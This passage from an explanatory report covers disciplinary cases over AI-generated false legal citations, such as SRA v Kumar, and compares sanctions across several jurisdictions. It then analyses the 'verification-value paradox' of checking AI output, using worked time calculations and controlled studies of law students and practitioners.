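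The first English case to reach a disciplinary tribunal arose separately from those referrals. The SRA brought proceedings against Abhishek Kumar, a registered foreign lawyer (one who qualified abroad and is regulated by the SRA), because he had been convicted of knowingly employing a client who had no right to work in the United Kingdom. The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal's *Solicitors Regulation Authority Ltd v Abhishek Kumar* (2026) describes how he then made matters worse.

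Kumar represented himself and used AI to write his formal answer to the charge, which he filed in March 2026. On 8 April the SRA told him about errors in the citations and directed him to *Ayinde*. He replied the next day, admitting he had used AI, apologising and offering corrections. But he had also used AI to write the reply, and it contained more false citations and quotations. He admitted this on 13 April.

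Kumar told the tribunal that he had been ill, lacked the expertise to verify AI output and thought that *Ayinde* did not apply to him because he was not a solicitor. The tribunal rejected these arguments and held that he had breached the principles on the administration of justice, public trust and integrity, as well as paragraph 1.4, the rule against misleading the court. The SRA had not accused him of dishonesty, so the case shows that a lawyer can breach both paragraph 1.4 and the integrity principle without being dishonest. But Kumar had described his conduct as reckless, so the case doesn't settle whether a wholly innocent error would breach either.

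The tribunal did not treat every error as misconduct. Under a 2026 Court of Appeal decision involving the law firm Dentons, a breach is misconduct only if competent and reputable solicitors would regard it as serious. The tribunal found that relying on cases for points they do not support met that standard, but typographical mistakes in case citations did not.

The tribunal struck Kumar off the register in August 2026 and said that it would have done so for either the conviction or the AI citations alone. This is the most severe sanction in the four jurisdictions for which false citations were a sufficient reason. But it was easier for the tribunal to say this because it was already striking him off, and it gave "very substantial weight" to his repeating the conduct within a month of the original filing. A lawyer with a clean record and one false filing would have good grounds for asking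 the tribunal to distinguish Kumar's case.

More cases may follow. The SRA already had investigations under way by the time of Kumar's case, according to ComplexDiscovery's *A lawyer fed AI citations to his own regulator*. One concerns an immigration solicitor who reported himself and admitted putting emails into ChatGPT to "improve" them, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Solicitors under probe after false case citations* (2026). The Inner Temple Library's *Barrister self-reports to BSB after citing fake cases in skeleton* (2026) says a barrister also reported herself to the Bar Standards Board in March after giving the High Court invented authorities.

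### No known penalty in New Zealand

As of early December 2026, no New Zealand lawyer appears to have been penalised for AI-generated citations. The New Zealand Law Society says that decision-makers have so far taken "an educative approach" while the profession and people without lawyers adapt. It warns that decision-makers may move towards enforcement, as courts and regulators overseas have done.

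The absence of penalties in New Zealand may mean that its courts have not yet had a serious case involving a lawyer, since the country is small and its best-known cases involve people representing themselves. It does not mean that New Zealand lawyers avoid AI. The firm Bell Gully has given the legal AI system Harvey to all of its more than 200 lawyers, according to LawFuel's *Bell Gully Bought Harvey Firm-Wide* (2026).

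### The outcomes compared

| Jurisdiction and case | What was filed | Explanation given | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, *Dayal* | List of authorities with false citations and summaries | Did not fully understand the AI tool; apologised | Two years' supervised practice; no firm of his own; no trust money |
| Australia, *Murray* | Documents citing reports that did not exist | Junior had used Google Scholar | Firm pays the costs it caused |
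| Australia, *JNE24* | Four false or unsupported citations | Trusted Claude and Copilot; apologised | A$8,371.30 and referral |
| Australia, "Ms G" | Material generated by AI | Apparently, that a paralegal had used AI without her knowledge | A$10,000 and referral; two barristers also referred |
| Australia, *Pasuengos* | Three invented cases | Junior used an AI-assisted search and nobody checked; both solicitors apologised | Both referred |
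| England, *Ayinde* (Forey) | Five invented cases | Denied using AI; gave accounts that the judges did not accept | £2,000 and referral |
| England, *Al-Haroun* (Hussain) | Numerous false citations, including invented cases | Relied on his client's research; apologised and reported himself | Referral |
| England, *Kumar* | False citations and quotations, repeated after a warning | Illness; lacked the expertise to check | Struck off |
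| Singapore, *Tajudin* | One invented case | "Typographical" error, then "placeholder", then AI | S$800 |
| Singapore, *Tan Hai Peng* | Two invented cases | Time pressure; reliance on a colleague and a paralegal | S$5,000 each |
| New Zealand | No known case involving a lawyer | None | None known |

### Do the penalties match a paramount duty?

The sums in the table are small, but a modest costs order is consistent with the duty to the court being paramount. "Paramount" means that the duty takes priority when it conflicts with a lawyer's other duties, and it does not determine the punishment for a breach.

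Costs orders are also a poor measure of how badly a lawyer has failed the court. If the other side's lawyer took ten minutes to expose an invented case central to an argument, but a day to trace one on a minor point, the minor citation would produce the larger bill, even though the central one put the court's decision at greater risk. The money also goes to the other side, although the lawyer's duty is to the court, which loses time as well.

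The regulators' sanctions are a better test because regulators can look at the breach itself. The Victorian solicitor lost his own practice, and the English tribunal regarded false citations as enough to justify striking Kumar off. Both sanctions fit a duty that the profession claims to put first. But these are only two cases, and in the Victorian one the sanction came about a year after the judgment. If the penalties fall short of the duty's importance, the main reason is that so few referrals have produced a visible result.

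It is too early to say whether the penalties deter anyone. *Blame the chatbot* (Neilson, 2026) reports that Stephen Gageler, the Chief Justice of Australia, said in November 2025 that the misuse of AI by litigants and lawyers had reached an "unsustainable pace". New cases worldwide have since become less frequent, but either better tools or fear of punishment could explain the decline.

### How much candour matters

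Lawyers who admit their mistakes early tend to avoid the worst consequences. Forey met the threshold for contempt partly because she denied using AI. Hussain admitted his failure and did not meet the threshold, but the judges relied on his not knowing that the citations were false rather than on his candour. Judge Gerrard withheld the names of the lawyers in *JNE24* and *Pasuengos* because they had been candid. In 2026, a Canadian disciplinary tribunal suspended a lawyer for six months. It found that she had presented ChatGPT-assisted case law, including three nonexistent cases, and then misled the court and her regulator about it (Law Society of Ireland, *Canadian lawyer 'misled court on AI use'*, 2026).

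Candour does not prevent a referral, however. The judge in *Dayal* believed the solicitor but still referred him, and the solicitor received tighter restrictions than any other lawyer in the table except Kumar. The lawyer in *Tajudin* gave the court a series of misleading descriptions and paid $800. Candour seems to matter most when a court is considering contempt or whether to name the lawyer. It has much less effect on the decision to refer or on costs, which depend largely on the other side's losses.

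A lawyer's reaction to learning that a cited case is fake matters partly because it is evidence of what the lawyer believed on the day of filing, which a judge can rarely see directly. Someone who made an honest mistake would normally be alarmed and start checking, so evasion suggests something worse.

Failing to deal with the error can also be a separate breach. QLS Proctor's *Legal reps referred over AI submissions* (2025) reports that the judges in the "Ms G" case said lawyers' obligations extend to "addressing difficulties when they are identified". A lawyer who files a false citation and then calls it a typographical error has failed the court twice, which justifies a heavier sanction than the false citation alone would.

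Kumar's case suggests that admitting the error is not enough. He admitted using AI within a day of the SRA's email and apologised, but he still had not checked the citations in his reply. The four cases cited in his original answer all have real counterparts, and the tribunal said that citing non-existent cases may be more serious than getting a real case's citation wrong. But his culpability was "very high" because he repeated the errors after the SRA had pointed them out.

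## Whether the duty to check cancels the time that AI saves

Lawyers use AI mainly to save time, but checking its output uses up some of the time saved. Joshua Yuvaraj, a senior lecturer at the University of Auckland, thinks it often uses up nearly all of it. He calls this the verification-value paradox.

### Yuvaraj's argument

Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues in four steps:

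1. Generative AI has no link to reality. It learns patterns in text, not the facts behind the text, so anything it produces may be false.
2. It is also opaque. The lawyer sees the question and the answer but not how the model got from one to the other.
3. Lawyers have paramount duties of honesty, integrity and not misleading the court, so they must check the output by hand.
4. The more time AI saves, the greater the need to check, so its net value to lawyers is often negligible.

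The paper is due to appear in volume 52 of the *Monash University Law Review*, according to Monash University's *CLARS Visiting Scholar Seminar* (2025). In *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), a commentary for general readers, Yuvaraj calls it a hypothesis that checking grows with efficiency. He reasons that as people trust AI more, its mistakes harm clients more, so checking becomes more important.

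Opacity matters less for citations than Yuvaraj suggests. A lawyer can open and read *Wingate* without knowing how a model came up with it. Opacity does more harm when the lawyer wants to know what the model left out.

He also uses "paramount" more loosely than the codes do. This weakens the argument only slightly, because the courts require checking anyway, and checking takes time whether or not the duty is paramount.

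Yuvaraj's argument is weakest where it moves from the importance of checking to the time checking takes. If a model writes a draft in ten minutes instead of an hour, the lawyer saves another 50 minutes but still has the same number of cases to open. Checking time depends on how many authorities there are and how much care each one needs. Yuvaraj would be right if faster drafting led lawyers to cite more cases. That is possible, since the newer models in Liu and colleagues' tests cited more cases per document than the older ones.

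### The calculation in hours

Yuvaraj sets an efficiency gain, meaning savings in time, salaries and other resources, against a verification cost, the cost of checking by hand that the output is accurate, complete and relevant. LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* quotes both definitions. Ramirez (2025), in *The paradox of the value of verification*, a post on the Spanish bar's website, writes the relation as a subtraction. Measured in hours, it is:

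V = S − C

- V is the net value of using AI.
- S is the time AI saves in finding authorities and writing.
- C is the time the lawyer spends checking the result and repairing it.

The checking time can be broken down further:

C = (n × c) + (b × f)

Here n is the number of authorities, c is the time to check one, b is the number that are bad, and f is the time to replace a bad one.

The figures in this example are invented. A written submission cites 30 authorities. Without AI, the lawyer would spend 5 hours finding the authorities and 10 hours writing. With AI, prompting and rewriting take 7 hours, so S is 8 hours. Checking each authority takes 20 minutes, or 10 hours in all. Three are bad, and replacing them takes 20 minutes each, which adds an hour.

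V = 8 − (10 + 1) = −3 hours

On these figures, the lawyer would have done better without AI. The break-even point is 14 minutes per authority, because 30 checks would then take 7 hours and the repairs another hour. A columnist on LLRX gives a similar example, in which an AI system does ten hours of research and returns 25 citations. The columnist supposes that checking them could take eight hours or more, which is at least 19 minutes each.

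### Only the extra checking counts

This calculation is biased against AI because it leaves out the reading that a careful lawyer does anyway. Suppose that without AI the lawyer would spend 15 minutes reading each authority before citing it. That adds 7.5 hours, for a total of 22.5. With AI the submission takes 18 hours (7 for prompting and rewriting, 10 for checking and 1 for repairs), which saves the lawyer 4.5 hours.

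The table gives both versions of the calculation and then changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Checking and repairs | Net value if AI is charged with all the checking | Net value if AI is charged only with the extra checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 h | −3 h | +4.5 h |
| The tool links each point to its source, so a check takes 12 minutes | 7 h | +1 h | +8.5 h |
| The tool makes no errors | 10 h | −2 h | +5.5 h |
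| The text is a private memo, and the lawyer checks only the ten authorities that matter most, one of which is bad | 3 h 40 min | +4 h 20 min | +6 h 50 min |

In the last row, the lawyer working without AI would also have read only ten authorities.

Of the three changes, the lower error rate helps least. Even a perfect tool would save only the hour spent on repairs, because the lawyer would still have to open all 30 cases to confirm that the citations are right. So better models save little checking time unless lawyers are allowed to check less. Links help more because they shorten every check, but they lead to the passage the tool chose, which may not be the one that matters.

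The table also assumes that the AI found the right cases. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of the New York courts' rules on AI, distinguishes errors in the output, such as a fabricated citation, from omissions, such as a controlling decision that the tool missed. A lawyer can find the errors by checking the draft against a database. Nothing in the draft points to an omission, so the lawyer can find one only by redoing the research.

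In the example, repeating the whole five-hour search would turn the saving of 4.5 hours into a loss of half an hour. But lawyers who research without AI miss cases too, and few repeat their searches. A second search of two hours would leave a saving of 2.5 hours.

### The critics and their critics

Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, a critique on a Canadian legal site, denies that there is a paradox. The columnist argues that checking is part of the lawyer's job, since lawyers already check juniors' memos, expert reports and partners' drafts. AI turns the lawyer from an author into an editor, and editing a decent first draft is quicker than starting from nothing. Yuvaraj has no data showing that cases found by AI take longer to check than cases found in other ways.

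The columnist also says that many litigators don't read the cases they cite, and rely on publishers' summaries or on citations copied from old submissions. Checking would be new for those litigators, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it is nothing new. But in *Tajudin*, Tan expected counsel to have read every case before citing it. On that standard, lawyers who skipped the reading already had a duty to do it, so AI did not create that work.

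A commenter who had practised for more than three decades replied that an invented case takes longer to check than a real one, because a lawyer can spend a long time looking for something that does not exist. The commenter added that cases cited in textbooks don't cause this problem. This is a fair point about the bad citations, and the example allows extra time for them, but it has little bearing on the other 27.

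The columnist also complains that Yuvaraj blames AI for the failures of general-purpose chatbots, which nobody should use for legal research, and that he cites only one product made for lawyers. The second complaint is wrong. The commenter quoted a passage in which Yuvaraj also describes the AI in Westlaw and Lexis as unreliable.

The columnist is more convincing in saying that firms adopt AI for gains across a whole file, not only in research. Yuvaraj gives one paragraph of his 28 pages to lawyers who never go to court. A post in Cybersecurity Law & Strategy (2026) proposes light checking for low-stakes work and heavy checking for core legal work. Both sides would probably accept this approach, since Yuvaraj agrees that the technology can be useful in some contexts.

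Software could also sort the citations so that the lawyer reads closely only those it flags, but this saves time by accepting some errors. In Verma's results for court opinions, GPT-4o wrongly flagged 34.9% of the good citations, or about ten in a submission with 30 good citations, and still missed about four in ten of the wrong page references. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly flagged only 4.1% of the good citations but missed more than six in ten of the wrong page references. Newer models may do better.

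Lawyers can also check less as they come to trust AI. Legg, McNamara and Alimardani (2025), in *The Promise and the Peril of the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, partly blame this on automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine produces, and "verification drift", a gradual slackening of checks. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 law students in India and found that those who had met fabricated citations reported checking more often. The researchers think that students start checking after a bad experience, but students who check more may also find more fabrications.

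If trust does dull checking, the time that experienced users report saving may partly be time they should have spent checking.

### What the controlled studies measured

The best evidence comes from trials that randomly assign people to work with or without AI. Most participants have been law students. The first such trial, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), found that GPT-4 made students much faster but improved their work only slightly.

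Daniel Schwarcz and other colleagues then tested newer tools in *AI-Powered Lawyering*. Students completed six tasks, such as a client email, a legal memo and a court motion. They used Vincent AI, which searches legal sources before it writes; OpenAI's o1-preview, which works through a problem in steps before answering; or no AI. Graders did not know who had used what. Quality improved significantly in four of the six tasks, according to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*. Productivity rose by 38% to 140% in five tasks, according to AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026).

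The researchers timed whole tasks, so the results include any checking the students did, but they don't show that the students checked enough. AI World reports that o1-preview introduced new hallucinations. Students using it therefore left in errors that a lawyer would have had to find before filing, so their measured gain overstates the gain for court work. The result for Vincent is more encouraging for lawyers, because AI World reports about as many hallucinations in work done with it as in work done without AI.

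In 2026, Schwarcz and three colleagues at the University of Minnesota came closer to testing the duty to check. About 100 students summarised the law in a set pack of materials. Half used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and were told to read the materials and check its output against them. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz explains that, contrary to his prediction, these students wrote better summaries and later did better on a new problem without AI.

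At the end of the session, everyone had about 20 minutes to revise a memo with AI, and the students who had written the strongest memos made them worse. Schwarcz suspects that they were tired, short of time and too ready to defer to the AI, although he says he can't be sure. Lawyers often do their final checks in those conditions, as Goh did in *Tan Hai Peng*. The trial is weak evidence about legal research in general, though, because the students had all the sources in front of them and didn't have to check whether a case existed.

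Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, measured review time with checking included. Courts in Los Angeles review thousands of undefended debt claims a year, and staff must confirm that each meets a list of legal requirements. The researchers built an assistant that extracts quotations from the case file, confirms that they appear there, and only then writes a recommendation with the quotations attached. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases, some with the assistant and some without.

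Students with the assistant were 25.9% faster on the average requirement and 6.0% more accurate. Their time included reading the recommendation, looking at the evidence and deciding. They sometimes made mistakes that students working alone would not have made, by accepting a wrong recommendation, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes. Students working alone got the requirement about the last payment date and time limit right 78% of the time, compared with 88% for students with the assistant.

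Students saved the most time when they had to search many pages for one fact. They saved less, and the saving was not statistically significant, when they had to trace who had owned the debt, which takes more reasoning. The researchers suggest that AI will help most with tasks in which checking an answer is quicker than finding it. Confirming that a case exists is such a task, but deciding whether a judgment supports a proposition is less clearly one, because the lawyer has to follow the reasoning whether finding the answer or checking it.

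How a tool presents its output also matters. Worledge and colleagues report that an earlier experiment with 206 law students, described in *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024), found that highlighting parts of a legal complaint cut the time taken by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Highlights direct readers to the original text instead of replacing it with a summary.

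Evidence from practising lawyers is weaker. The law firm Ashurst ran trials with 411 partners, lawyers and staff from late 2023 to early 2024. City AM's *Landmark report reveals GenAI's time-saving impact on legal work* reports a 45% time saving on first drafts of legal briefings, but most checking happens after the first draft.

A small medical study supports Yuvaraj. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), physicians rated AI-drafted patient reports in 24 cases about as good as their own (4.86 out of 10, where 5 meant their usual standard). They reported no real saving in time, because they remained responsible for each report and had to verify all of it. Only three physicians took part, and the time figures are their impressions.

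In *Insurance Thought Leadership*, a researcher who co-wrote *AI-Powered Lawyering* concedes that reviewing and correcting AI work has often been slower than doing the work directly, particularly for highly skilled lawyers, but says that newer evidence is beginning to reverse this. The trials support him for tasks with a limited set of sources. Nobody seems to have run the trial that would settle the matter for court work, which would time practising lawyers researching an open question, with or without AI, until they had opened every authority.

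### Should checking scale with the stakes?

Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association issued in 2024, explicitly makes how much American lawyers should check depend on the tool and the task, as Williams explains. A lawyer may check less if earlier testing gives a reasonable basis for relying on the results. The opinion has no force in the four jurisdictions, and Justice Mohan's judgment in *Tan Hai Peng* does not allow lawyers to check less on that basis.

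Yuvaraj says that lawyers must exhaustively verify anything an AI model produces, but also that the need to verify grows with the importance of the output. These claims conflict, because if every output needs exhaustive checking, its importance cannot affect how much it needs.

Williams notes that to decide how much checking is proportionate, a lawyer needs to know how often a tool fails at a given task, how serious the failures are, and how likely a reviewer is to catch them. Nobody has published that evidence in a usable form, so a lawyer who checks less can only guess whether the checking is enough.

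Checking only a sample of the citations saves time but is likely to miss bad ones. In the example, where three of the 30 authorities are bad, a lawyer who opened ten at random would have a 28% chance of finding none of the three and only about a 3% chance of finding them all. If the lawyer relied on the tool instead, it would have to get fewer than about one citation in 3,000 wrong for a submission with 30 citations to have less than a 1% chance of containing a bad one, assuming errors are independent. The best model in Liu and colleagues' tests invented about one in 80.

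Lawyers also can't be left to decide how much to check based only on their own costs. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) says lawyers still check AI-generated briefs because sanctions make skipping the check cost more than doing it. That depends on the sanction. The S$800 that the lawyer in *Tajudin* paid is probably less than the value of ten hours of his time, so the threat of a referral has to be the main deterrent. Even a lawyer who estimated the risk perfectly would not count the hours that the opponent and the judge lose.

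For documents filed in court, the better view is that the lawyer must open every authority, but how much of each one to read depends on its role in the argument. A case that the argument depends on deserves a full reading and a careful check of later decisions. A well-known case cited for an undisputed principle may need only the relevant passage. This still saves time, because most submissions depend on a few cases. Outside court, the main risk falls on a client who can be told about it, so lawyers have more room to adjust how much they check.

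### Legal aid and small firms

The duty is the same for every lawyer, but checking takes some lawyers longer. A large firm with commercial databases and a tool that links to sources might take the 12 minutes per authority in the table, while a law centre using free websites might need the full 20. For a submission with 30 authorities, the difference is four hours.

Williams finds the same pattern in New York, where official guidance tells legal aid programmes to track their own error rates. He thinks this gives the job of evaluating AI to the people least equipped to do it, and he wants computing researchers to supply shared benchmarks instead.

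Legal aid lawyers have nevertheless adopted AI quickly. In Illinois, 90% of legal aid professionals reported little or no AI use in 2024, and 74% reported using it a year later, according to Williams. Chien and Kim, in *Generative AI and Legal Aid*, gave 91 people in legal aid paid AI tools for one to two months, and 90% said their productivity had risen. These self-reports don't establish that the participants saved time once checking is counted.

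Tests on research are less promising. In *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026), experienced public defenders put 100 queries to NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user supplies. The tool had relevant briefs to draw on, but 66% of its answers had problems.

AI may save legal aid organisations time most safely on work that has no citations to check. LawNext's *Legal Aid Organizations Embrace AI at Twice the Rate of Other Lawyers* (2025) describes a voice agent that Legal Aid of North Carolina is testing to take initial enquiries around the clock in several languages. The aim is to let the organisation's 200 lawyers spend more time on court work. Taking enquiries has other risks, such as turning away someone with a good claim.

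If strict checking makes lawyers more expensive, some people will go without one and ask a chatbot. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) studied Reddit users' accounts of acting on AI-generated legal advice. Most of the accounts mentioned no verification, though some users may have checked without saying so. A lawyer who checks every citation but takes fewer clients may therefore leave more false citations in the courts than one who checks less and takes more clients.

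That is a reason to make checks cheaper and quicker, for example through free databases that link to the exact paragraph and list later decisions, but a weak reason to lighten the duty in legal aid cases. A tenant facing homelessness has more to lose from an invented case than Qatar National Bank, and less money to correct the error.
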